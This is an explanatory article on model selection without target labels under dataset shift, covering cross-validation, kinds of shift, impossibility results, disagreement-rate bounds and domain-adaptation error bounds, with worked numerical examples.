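# Model Selection Without Target Labels Under Dataset Shift

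## What is the problem of choosing a model without target labels?

Model selection without target labels is the problem of choosing among trained classifiers when the only labelled examples come from a different population than the one the chosen classifier will be used on. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "disease". It learns from examples that people have already marked with the correct class, called a label. The distribution these examples come from is the source, and the distribution the classifier will be used on is the target. The developer has inputs from the target but no labels for them.

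*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other scanners because of its mechanical configuration, calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol, so a system trained on the other scanners' images would do badly on the new scanner's images. The new scanner produces images from its first day, but labelling them takes radiologists' time.

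The hospital still has to install a model, and it usually has many to choose from. Developers train a network under different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which they fix before training starts) and save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training. Each trained model, checkpoint or setting under consideration is a candidate model, so three checkpoints of one network, saved after 10, 20 and 30 passes through the data, are three candidates. The pool can be very large. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, a study of brain, chest and eye images, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) worked with roughly 16,500 combinations of algorithm, hyperparameters and training iteration.

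### How validation works when the data stay the same

Choosing a model is routine when the developer has labels from the target population. A model's score on its training examples is too optimistic, a problem researchers had noticed by the early 1930s, according to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009). The developer therefore sets aside part of the labelled data, trains every candidate on the rest, and chooses the one with the lowest error on the held-out examples. A candidate that misclassifies 100 of 1,000 held-out examples has an estimated error of 10%.

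A single split leaves a good deal to luck. V-fold cross-validation cuts the data into V parts of about equal size and trains V times, leaving out a different part each time. The estimate is the average error on the parts left out:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i\in A_j}\ell\big(h_{-j}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $A_j$ is the $j$-th part, $h_{-j}$ is the model trained without it, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. To tune a hyperparameter, the developer repeats the computation for each value and keeps the value with the smallest average loss.

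Estimating a model's error on held-out examples is justified when those examples play no part in training and come from the same distribution as the examples the model will be used on later. Arlot and Celisse show that the expected value of a hold-out estimate then equals the expected error of a model trained only on the examples that were not held out. The only bias comes from training on somewhat fewer examples than the final model will have.

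### Why the estimate loses its justification

Target error is the share of target inputs that a model misclassifies. If a classifier gets 150 of every 1,000 images from the new scanner wrong, its target error is 15%. Target risk is the same idea for a general loss:

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Validation on source data averages the same loss over the source distribution $p_S$ instead of the target distribution $p_T$. A larger source validation set brings the estimate closer to the source risk $R_S$, but the procedure does not ensure that $R_S$ is close to the target risk $R_T$. Kouw and Loog trace this gap to Hoeffding's inequality, which underlies many standard guarantees. The inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its own expected value, but not how far it is from the expected value under another distribution.

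Cross-validation on the training data can choose a poor model even in a very simple problem. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve. The curve was the same for the training and test data, but the training inputs clustered around 1 and the test inputs around 2. They used tenfold cross-validation to choose how strongly the fit should favour training points that resembled the test inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chosen lines had a mean test error of 0.356, compared with 0.069 when the test error itself was used to choose.

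When source data come from several places, one remedy is to hold out one whole place at a time, so that validation itself involves a shift. However, the shifts among known places may not resemble the shift to a new one. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a rule of this kind, fixed in advance, on 14 target domains from two image collections. It did better than ordinary pooled validation on five domains and worse on nine. The average difference was about 0.1 percentage points in its favour, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.0, so the experiment neither confirmed nor ruled out a gain.

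### Kinds of shift, overlap and calibration

Dataset shift is any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues give the example of an email filter that took years to develop, by which time the types of spam may have changed. The joint distribution factors as $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$ or as $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$, and each of the common special cases holds one of these factors fixed between source and target.

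Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Kouw and Loog's example is a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square meets too many people who live in the centre, but the opinions of central and outlying residents do not change.

Under label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. For instance, a new maintenance policy might make faults rarer without changing the readings a faulty machine gives. Kouw and Loog call label shift "prior shift".

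Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. For example, suppose a system learns to predict whether patients will have "complications", and doctors later start counting more conditions as complications. The same patient can then get a different label. Kouw and Loog use the term only when the input distribution stays the same, but a wider usage allows it to change too.

Real changes may not fit any one of these descriptions. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis. A flu season changes how common a disease is, and mutations or partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Together, these changes violate the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

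Overlap is a separate condition that requires every kind of input found in the target to also occur in the source. If the source contains only adult patients and the target includes infants, the condition fails, and no source label bears directly on infants. Overlap matters for methods that weight each source example by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability, so that source data can stand in for target data. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the guarantees for training with such weights typically become vacuous when the source does not cover the target.

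A model is calibrated on a distribution if its confidence matches its accuracy there. For example, of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. If only 60% are correct, the model is overconfident. Measuring a model's confidence on target inputs doesn't require labels, but checking its calibration there does, and a model that is well calibrated on the source distribution may be poorly calibrated on the target.

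### An example with two groups

Suppose we have two candidate models, and inputs fall into two groups, A and B, which we can tell apart from the input alone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source inputs | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target inputs | 30% | 70% |
| Error of model 1, measured on source data | 5% | 30% |
| Error of model 2, measured on source data | 10% | 15% |

Source validation weights the two groups by their source proportions. Model 1's error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, and model 2's is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. With enough held-out data, validation will reliably pick model 1. But model 1 leads only because it is more accurate on group A, which makes up less than a third of the target. If the error rates within each group stay the same on the target, model 2 is the better choice there, with an error rate of 13.5% against model 1's 22.5%.

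The difficulty is that we can't check this condition without target labels. We can estimate the 30/70 split from a sample of unlabelled target inputs. We can also run both models on the sample to estimate their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they predict different classes (20% in this example). But the sample doesn't show how often either model is wrong in group B of the target, or which model is right when they differ.

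### Estimating, ranking and detecting

Without target labels, people try to do three different things. They estimate a model's target error to decide whether the model is good enough to use, rank the candidates to choose the best, or detect whether the data have changed at all. A method that does one of these well will not necessarily do the others well.

Detecting a shift requires the least information. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats detection as a two-sample test, which checks whether the source and target inputs give enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that both come from one distribution. In the example, about 70 of 100 target inputs would come from group B, compared with an expected 20 of 100 source inputs, so the shift would be easy to detect. But the test uses only the inputs, so it would detect the shift just as easily if both models erred on 10%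 of each group, in which case the shift would do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a similar case in which two classes form well-separated clusters and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A model that separates the clusters well in the source still does so in the target.

The absence of an alarm is not a reliable guide either. If the groups keep their 80/20 shares but the correct labels in group B change, a test on inputs cannot detect this, even as errors increase.

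For these reasons, some researchers try to detect only harmful shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when the target risk exceeds the source risk by more than a chosen tolerance, but their method needs true labels for at least some target inputs, even if they arrive late. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model on the inputs that look most typical of the target, which also requires labeling those inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimates and sets the alarm threshold to control false alarms. The method's power to detect harm depends on how well those estimates track the true errors, so the problem of estimation remains.

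Estimating target error is also a different problem from ranking candidates. Choosing between two candidates requires only the sign of the difference between their errors. A selection criterion is a score computed without target labels and used to choose a candidate; some papers call it a "validator" or "scorer". If a criterion understated every model's target error by exactly eight points, its estimates would be badly misleading, but it would still rank the candidates correctly. Accurate estimates can also produce the wrong ranking. If two models have true errors of 10% and 11%, estimates of 10.6% and 10.4% are each within 0.6 points of the truth, but choosing the model with the lower estimate would select the worse one.

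Ranking therefore depends on whether the bias is even across candidates. In the two-group example, source validation overstates model 1's performance far more than model 2's, because model 1 is weak on the group that grows. Even without shift, the best method for estimating risk may not be the best for choosing a model. Arlot and Celisse cite experiments by Breiman and Spector in which leaving out one example at a time gave the best estimates of risk, while tenfold cross-validation was more accurate for choosing a model. A perfect ranking still does not show whether the best candidate is good enough to use, since it may make too many mistakes for a clinic.

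### Tuning with target labels in published research

Much of the research on this problem belongs to unsupervised domain adaptation, where researchers train a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data so that it does well on the target. The benchmarks in this field include target labels because researchers need them to measure success. Many researchers have also used these labels to choose the model, which is called oracle selection.

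Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Thirty-five came with official code, and 30 of those codebases selected models using the full set of target labels. Six of the papers named an established label-free criterion in the text, but the code for five of them used the target labels instead.

The habit had a practical reason. An adaptation method typically has a weight that sets how much the unlabelled target data influence training. *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) argues that tuning two such weights on source data would most likely set both to zero, because target data do not improve accuracy on the source. Its experiments instead tuned the weights with labelled target data for one pair of domains and reused the values on the others. *A Survey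 of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists further compromises, from one labelled target example per class to a validation set of 1,000 target examples. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You et al., 2019) objects that anyone with such labels would often do better to train on them.

Some researchers still use target accuracy to choose models. In one set of tests, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects the new method's model without target labels, but the rival methods' scores all come from models chosen by target accuracy.

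Accuracies obtained by choosing models with target labels overstate what a user would get, because the user has no such labels to choose with. When the same labels are used both to select a model and to measure its accuracy, the score is also partly due to chance. *Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) warned early on that such accuracies are overstated, and Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, blame the practice for over-optimism about the field's progress. In the medical-imaging study by Xiong and colleagues, even the best label-free choices fell 6.4 percentage points short of oracle selection on average, and target labels were needed to identify which criteria had made those choices.

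## What does unlabelled target data show when nothing is assumed about the shift?

Without assumptions about how the target differs from the source, unlabelled target data cannot show how accurate a classifier is on the target or which of two classifiers is more accurate. The data can still put an upper bound on the difference between the two classifiers' error rates.

### Two worlds with the same data

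If nothing is assumed about the shift, the target error of any classifier $h$ could be 0% or 100%, whatever the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs. It is 0% if the correct label of every target input is the class that $h$ predicts, and 100% if the correct label is always some other class. The two cases have the same source data and target inputs, and differ only in the target labels, which the developer does not have.

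A method for estimating target error uses only the source data, the target inputs and the classifier, so it gives the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 12% is off by 12 points in the first world and 88 points in the second, and any estimate is off by at least 50 points in one of them. The true error could also lie between 0% and 100%. For example, the developer would have the same data if $h$ were wrong on 30% of target inputs.

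Collecting more unlabelled data does not help. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution $p_T(x)$, but that distribution is identical in all these worlds, so even knowing it exactly would not determine the error.

The same construction reverses rankings. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of target inputs. If model 1's predictions are all correct, its error is 0% and model 2's is 20%. If model 2's predictions are all correct, the errors swap. A selection criterion gives each model the same score in both cases, so it picks the worse model in one of them. In a larger pool, any candidate could be error-free, including the one the criterion ranks last.

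Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved an early result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They showed that some pairs of tasks cannot be told apart without target labels, yet weighting the source examples to resemble the target greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. A developer choosing between a model trained with weights and one trained without them would have the same evidence in both tasks.

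The problem also arises in cases much less far-fetched than a world in which every prediction is wrong. Suppose the source consists of two clusters on a plane, with class A at the upper right and class B at the lower left. One candidate classifies points by their horizontal position and the other by their vertical position, and both are perfect on the source. The target inputs lie at the upper left and lower right, where the candidates disagree on every point. Even a developer who knows that one of the two is perfect on the target cannot tell which. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses a similar symmetric example to show that no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data will settle some choices, although a few target labels would.

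Hedging can also make predictions less informative. Some classifiers return a prediction set, which lists plausible labels instead of choosing one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied sets that must include the correct label at a required rate, such as 90%, within every class. Listing every label would always meet this requirement but give the user no information. They compared two possible targets with the same inputs. In the first, a certain class occurs only in one region of the input space. In the second, it also occurs in another region, where the classifier rates it implausible. A rule without target labels can meet the requirement in the second target only by often listing the class in that other region. The same entries would appear in the first target, where they only make the sets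 longer.

### When target accuracy is identifiable

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider the case where the full source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the full distribution of target inputs $p_T(x)$ are known. They show in Proposition 1 that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if these two distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, uniquely determine the target label probabilities $p_T(y\mid x)$.

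One direction is simple. If the label probabilities are known, so is the error:

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\big[1-p_T(h(x)\mid x)\big]$$

Conversely, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities, $p$ and $p'$, both fit what is known. With two classes, we can build a classifier that predicts whichever class is more probable under $p$ than under $p'$ for each input. Its error under $p$ is lower than its error under $p'$ by the average of $|p(1\mid x)-p'(1\mid x)|$ over the target inputs. This gap is positive if the probabilities differ on any non-negligible share of inputs, so the classifier's accuracy is not identifiable.

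Suppose half of the target scans are bright and half are dark, and two possibilities remain for how common the disease is in each group.

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease in bright scans | 90% | 70% |
| Probability of disease in dark scans | 20% | 40% |
| Error of a model that predicts disease only for bright scans | 15% | 35% |
| Error of a model that always predicts disease | 45% | 45% |

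The first model's error could be 15% or 35%, and unlabelled scans are not enough to tell which. The second model's error is 45% either way, because the two changes cancel out. So a particular classifier's accuracy can be identifiable even when the label probabilities are not, which is why the proposition has to be about arbitrary classifiers.

The example also shows that it can be possible to rank models without being able to estimate their error. The first model is better under both possibilities, so a developer who had narrowed the target down to these two could choose correctly without knowing the chosen model's error. The best class to predict for each scan is also the same under both possibilities, but the error of predicting it differs. Garg and colleagues' statement that identifying accuracy is just as hard as identifying the optimal predictor is therefore true only if "predictor"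 means the full label probabilities.

### The same data under covariate shift and label shift

Garg and colleagues show as a corollary that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Their example has two classes and inputs that are single numbers. In the source, each class's inputs follow a different bell curve with variance 1, and a share $\alpha$ of examples belongs to class 0. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves, but with a share $\beta$ from the curve that class 0 follows in the source.

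Both covariate shift and label shift can explain this change. Under label shift, each curve still describes the inputs of the same class, so class 0 now makes up a share $\beta$ of the target. Under covariate shift, each input value keeps the label probabilities it had in the source.

For example, if the curves are centred at −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 50% and $\beta$ is 90%, then class 1 makes up 10% of the target under label shift and 28% under covariate shift. The covariate shift figure is higher because the curves overlap. In the source, input values typical of the left-hand curve have on average a 22.5% chance of belonging to class 1, and values typical of the right-hand curve have a 77.5% chance. Covariate shift leaves those chances unchanged, so the share of class 1 in the target is 0.9 × 22.5% + 0.1 × 77.5% = 28%.

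| | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a model that always predicts class 0 | 10% | 28% |
| Error of a model that predicts class 1 for inputs above 0 | 16% | 16% |

A method that is right about the first model under one assumption is wrong by 18 points under the other. The constant model is better under label shift, but the threshold model is better under covariate shift. Unlabelled data cannot show which explanation is correct, because both imply exactly the same target inputs.

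Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but the threshold model is an exception, which a sign error in their derivation hides. Write $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ for the two curves and let $r(x)=\phi_0(x)\,\phi_1(x)/p_S(x)$. The correct difference for a classifier $f$ is

$$R_{\text{covariate}}(f)-R_{\text{label}}(f)=(\alpha-\beta)\left(\int_{f(x)=1} r(x)\,dx-\int_{f(x)=0} r(x)\,dx\right)$$

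When $\alpha$ is 50%, a threshold halfway between the curves makes the two integrals equal, so the errors are equal too. For a model that always predicts the same class, one integral is zero and the other is positive, so its errors differ whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. The corollary therefore still holds.

### How far the negative result reaches

These results don't rule out estimating accuracy when the developer has good reason to restrict the shift. Covariate shift with overlap fixes the target label probabilities, and so does label shift if the classes' input distributions are sufficiently distinct. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) considers a less familiar restriction, in which the labels and a limited number of input features may shift but the distribution of the other features given them stays the same. The target can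 then be identifiable if the distributions of the other features differ enough. If every feature may shift, the assumption restricts nothing and the target is no longer identifiable. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption about the shift. Label shift implies that the target inputs are a mixture of the source's within-class distributions, so inputs that no such mixture could produce would rule it out. Covariate shift puts no comparable constraint on the inputs. A developer can check the overlap between source and target inputs, but unlabelled data cannot show whether the label probabilities for a given input stayed the same.

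The two-worlds argument also doesn't show how likely each world is. Garg and colleagues propose an estimator, average thresholded confidence, that was accurate on many benchmarks, and they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. Its success is evidence that the benchmark shifts suited the method. Unlabelled scans alone cannot show whether a new hospital's shift resembles those in the benchmarks.

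### What the disagreement rate establishes

One kind of conclusion needs no assumption about the shift. When two models predict the same class for an input, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree can make their errors differ. On each of those inputs, at least one model is wrong. If $d$ is the disagreement rate on the target, then

$$\big|R_T(h_1)-R_T(h_2)\big|\;\le\; d\;\le\; R_T(h_1)+R_T(h_2)$$

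*Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) derives the second inequality from the triangle inequality. If two models disagree on 20% of target inputs, their error rates differ by at most 20 percentage points and add up to at least 20%, so at least one model errs on 10% or more. A clinic that tolerates at most 5% error would know that at least one model is unsuitable, though not which. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the models disagreed on 20% of inputs and had target errors of 22.5% and 13.5%, which satisfies both bounds.

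These bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions. If model 1 is always right, its error is 0 and model 2's error is $d$, so the difference and the sum of the two errors both equal $d$.

With two classes, exactly one model is wrong wherever they disagree. The better model is therefore the one that is right on more than half of the disagreements, and the inputs on which they agree have no bearing on the ranking. They do matter for the level of error. A lemma in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the relation for two classes:

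$$P(\text{both wrong})=\frac{R_T(h_1)+R_T(h_2)}{2}-\frac{d}{2}$$

Unlabelled target data show how often two models disagree, but not how often both are wrong. If the models disagree on 20% of inputs, both could be wrong on between 0% and 80% of inputs, so their average error could be between 10% and 90%.

Low disagreement between classifiers is therefore not evidence of low error. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two classifiers that disagree cannot both be perfect, but complete agreement shows only that they have the same accuracy, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake give the extreme case of a learning algorithm that always outputs the same constant prediction, so its models never disagree, however often they are wrong.

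Madani and colleagues also show how an assumption about the models can strengthen the lower bound. If the same algorithm produces both models from independently drawn training sets, and there are two classes, the algorithm's average error is at least

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

where $d$ is now the average disagreement rate over such pairs. For 20% disagreement this gives 11.3%, slightly more than the 10% that follows without the assumption.

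Outside knowledge of the class proportions can give another lower bound on error. In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel, a classifier answers "a" four times and "b" six times on a ten-item test. If seven of the correct answers are "a", the classifier must have missed at least three of them, so its error is at least 30%. The answer counts alone don't bound the error, since all ten answers could be right or all ten wrong.

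The upper bound on the difference is the more useful result for model selection. If two checkpoints disagree on 1% of target inputs, choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, so there is little reason to keep comparing them unless some mistakes matter much more than others. For example, that 1% could include most of the scans that show a rare tumour.

The bound also helps with larger pools. Suppose checkpoint 2 disagrees with each of checkpoints 1 and 3 on 10% of inputs, while checkpoints 1 and 3 disagree on 20%. Checkpoint 2 can be at most 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, but either of the others could be 20 points less accurate. Choosing the candidate with the smallest maximum disagreement with any other candidate therefore minimises the worst possible loss from selection. This rule does not show that checkpoint 2 is the most accurate, and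 all three could still be poor.

More unlabelled data makes the measured disagreement rate between two models more precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rate measured on 10,000 random target inputs is within about 1.4 points of the true rate with at least 95% probability, provided that neither model learned from those inputs. Comparing many pairs of models at once requires a wider margin.

### Detecting a change without knowing its effect

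Tests on unlabelled inputs can detect a change but not whether it does harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* describes a case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in which a detector that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the change, with some delay, while the model's ability to separate the classes stayed fairly stable. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, found that standard detectors reacted strongly on four datasets where accuracy did not fall meaningfully. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, one reason for such alarms is that a network's internal features can change in directions that its final classification step ignores.

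Tests on inputs also miss harm from a change in the labels alone, such as the random labelling errors in an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026). *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes this limit for unsupervised detectors of concept shift, which monitor the inputs on the assumption that inputs and label probabilities often change together.

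Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect harm more directly in models for tabular data. Their method briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its own predictions on the target inputs while still fitting some labelled source examples. If the model can do both easily, the method raises an alarm. It matched or outperformed rival detectors on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. But their proof that the signal separates shifted from unshifted data covers only severe shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. The signal also depends only on the model, the labelled source examples and the target inputs, so it would be the same whether the target predictions were all right or all wrong.

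## Do the usual assumptions about the shift make selection possible?

Researchers usually restrict the shift by assuming some combination of three things: covariate shift holds, source and target inputs have similar distributions, and some single classifier does well on both domains. The second and third assumptions together put an upper bound on a classifier's target error. However, nobody can check the third without target labels, and the bound is a poor guide to which candidate is best.

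### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound from which much of this research starts. It concerns a class $\mathcal H$ of two-class classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. For every classifier $h$ in the class,

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(p_S,p_T)+\lambda$$

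The first term is the source error, which the developer can estimate from held-out source data. The second is half of a divergence between the two input distributions:

$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(p_S,p_T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim p_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim p_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

This is the largest change in disagreement rate, from source to target, for any pair of classifiers in the class. If two of them disagree on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, half the divergence is at least 25 percentage points. The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the class reaches on both domains:

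$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big]$$

If the best compromise misclassifies 2% of source inputs and 4% of target inputs, λ is 6%.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains λ. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their target disagreement rate. That rate exceeds their source disagreement rate by at most half the divergence, and their source disagreement rate is at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

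Measuring the divergence requires no class labels. The developer marks each input as "source" or "target" and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the two samples are the same size and the best classifier has error $e$, half the divergence is $1-2e$. This is zero when the error is 50% and 80 percentage points when the error is 10%. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes of classifiers, so developers train an approximate one. It makes more errors than the best one would, so the divergence they measure on the sample is too small.

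There is also sampling error to allow for. The full theorem adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For a modest VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, this adds 57 percentage points with 10,000 inputs per domain and 7 points with a million.

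A more basic limitation for model selection is that the bound ranks candidates from the same class exactly as source validation does, because the divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in that class. In the earlier example, group B grew from 20% of source inputs to 70% of target inputs. If the class includes two classifiers that disagree on exactly group B, and only the group shares change, half the divergence is 50 points. The bound is then lower for model 1 (60% + λ) than for model 2 (61% + λ), although model 1 has the higher target error (22.5% versus 13.5%).

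Estimating λ would require target labels, because source data supply only one of the two errors in the sum. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a good target classifier. Even knowing that λ is zero would not tell a developer which classifier attains it. In the earlier example with two clusters on a plane, λ is zero whether the horizontal or the vertical classifier is the right one.

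### Matching the domains can swap the classes

One way to adapt a model is to make the first two terms of the bound small. A network can learn a representation, meaning a set of features computed from the input, in which source and target inputs look alike, and a classifier can use these features to reach low source error. A representation is invariant if its features have the same distribution in both domains.

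*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this fails completely. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1½. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either domain.

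Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Source and target features then have the same distribution, uniform between 0 and 1. But class 1 occupies the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target, so the classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

A different representation would have worked, one that still adds 1 to negative inputs but replaces each positive input $x$ with $2-x$. It matches the features just as well and puts class 1 in the upper half in both domains.

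| | Positive inputs become $x-1$ | Positive inputs become $2-x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence between the features | 0 | 0 |
| λ for classifiers that use the features | 100% | 0% |
| Target error | 100% | 0% |

The representations have identical values in the rows that a developer can measure. The bound still holds for the first representation because λ has risen to 100%. Before adaptation, with classifiers that predict class 1 inside an interval, λ was zero and half the divergence was 100 points. Adaptation replaced this measurable divergence term with an equally large λ, which nobody can measure.

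In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove that fixing a representation cannot increase the divergence or decrease λ, because it restricts the class to classifiers that use the representation's features. They also point out that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for the features, since a representation may give the same features to inputs with different labels.

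Their counterexample resembles the one with two clusters on a plane, where one candidate uses only a point's horizontal position and the other only its vertical position. Each variable has the same distribution in both domains, so both candidates have zero divergence and zero source error, but their target errors are 0% and 100%. A perfect invariant representation exists here, but a developer who was guaranteed this still could not tell which candidate uses it.

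### When class proportions differ

Invariance also has a cost whenever the classes have different proportions in the two domains. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for two classes and any classifier $h$ that uses a representation $Z$,

$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(p_S^Y,p_T^Y)-d_{JS}(p_S^Z,p_T^Z)\Big)^2$$

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $p^Y$ is the distribution of labels, $p^Z$ is the distribution of features, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no values.

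Suppose that half of source patients and 10% of target patients have a disease, and that the features have the same distribution in both domains. The inequality implies that the source and target error rates add up to at least 7.3%. A simpler argument gives a much stronger bound. The model predicts disease at the same rate in both domains, and its error rate in each is at least the gap between that rate and the true one. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 40%, so a model with no source errors would misclassify at least 40% of target patients.

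Errors can be large even when the class proportions match across domains. In the example with swapped classes, each class makes up half of both domains, so the inequality's lower bound is zero, but the two errors add up to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for this problem in experiments on three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. They trained domain-adversarial neural networks, in which one network learns features that prevent a second network from telling the domains apart. On all four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source training accuracy kept rising. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest source training accuracy would have missed the one with the highest target accuracy. The results fit the theory, but the collections differ in much more than class proportions,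 so the experiment does not prove that the proportions caused the decline.

### Distance as a selection criterion

A small measured distance between domains is therefore not a safe selection criterion. A representation that maps every input to the same value has a distance of zero but is useless for classification. Adding source error to the criterion excludes that case, but it does not exclude a representation that swaps the classes in the target domain.

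The distance can also be smaller for the worse problem, even before any representation has been learned. Johansson and colleagues compare two pairs of distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance based on differences between averages of smooth functions. In the first pair, the source covers every kind of target input. In the second, it misses a considerable part of the target, yet the discrepancy is smaller. They propose penalising only the lack of coverage, which gives a value of 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Their bound on target error still contains a term for information lost in the representation, which the developer cannot observe.

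This is a practical concern when the source and target only partly overlap. If the source contains all ten digits and the target only seven, the distributions differ, but the source training data covers every kind of target image. Forcing the features to match can then make the model worse. Johansson and colleagues report that, in their examples, training on source labels alone often did better than learning invariant representations.

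Adaptation can still work when theory offers no guarantee. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on a benchmark in which the source is plain digits and the target is digits laid over colour photographs. The two sets of images have essentially no overlap, so no guarantee applies. Training on source labels alone still gave more than 55% target accuracy, and adding unlabelled target images raised this to more than 80%, compared with more than 95% for training with target labels. Matching the domains here mostly aligned each target class with the same source class, but a developer with a new dataset cannot tell from the distance between the domains whether this has happened.

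### Covariate shift does not replace the other assumptions

Since λ is out of reach, it would be convenient if covariate shift could take its place. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David and colleagues show that it cannot. Their two theorems each combine covariate shift with one of the other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Enough for learning? | Condition on the class of classifiers |
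|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small λ | No | Within some part of the input space, the regions assigned to class 1 form a nested chain of at least three sets |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No | The VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs |
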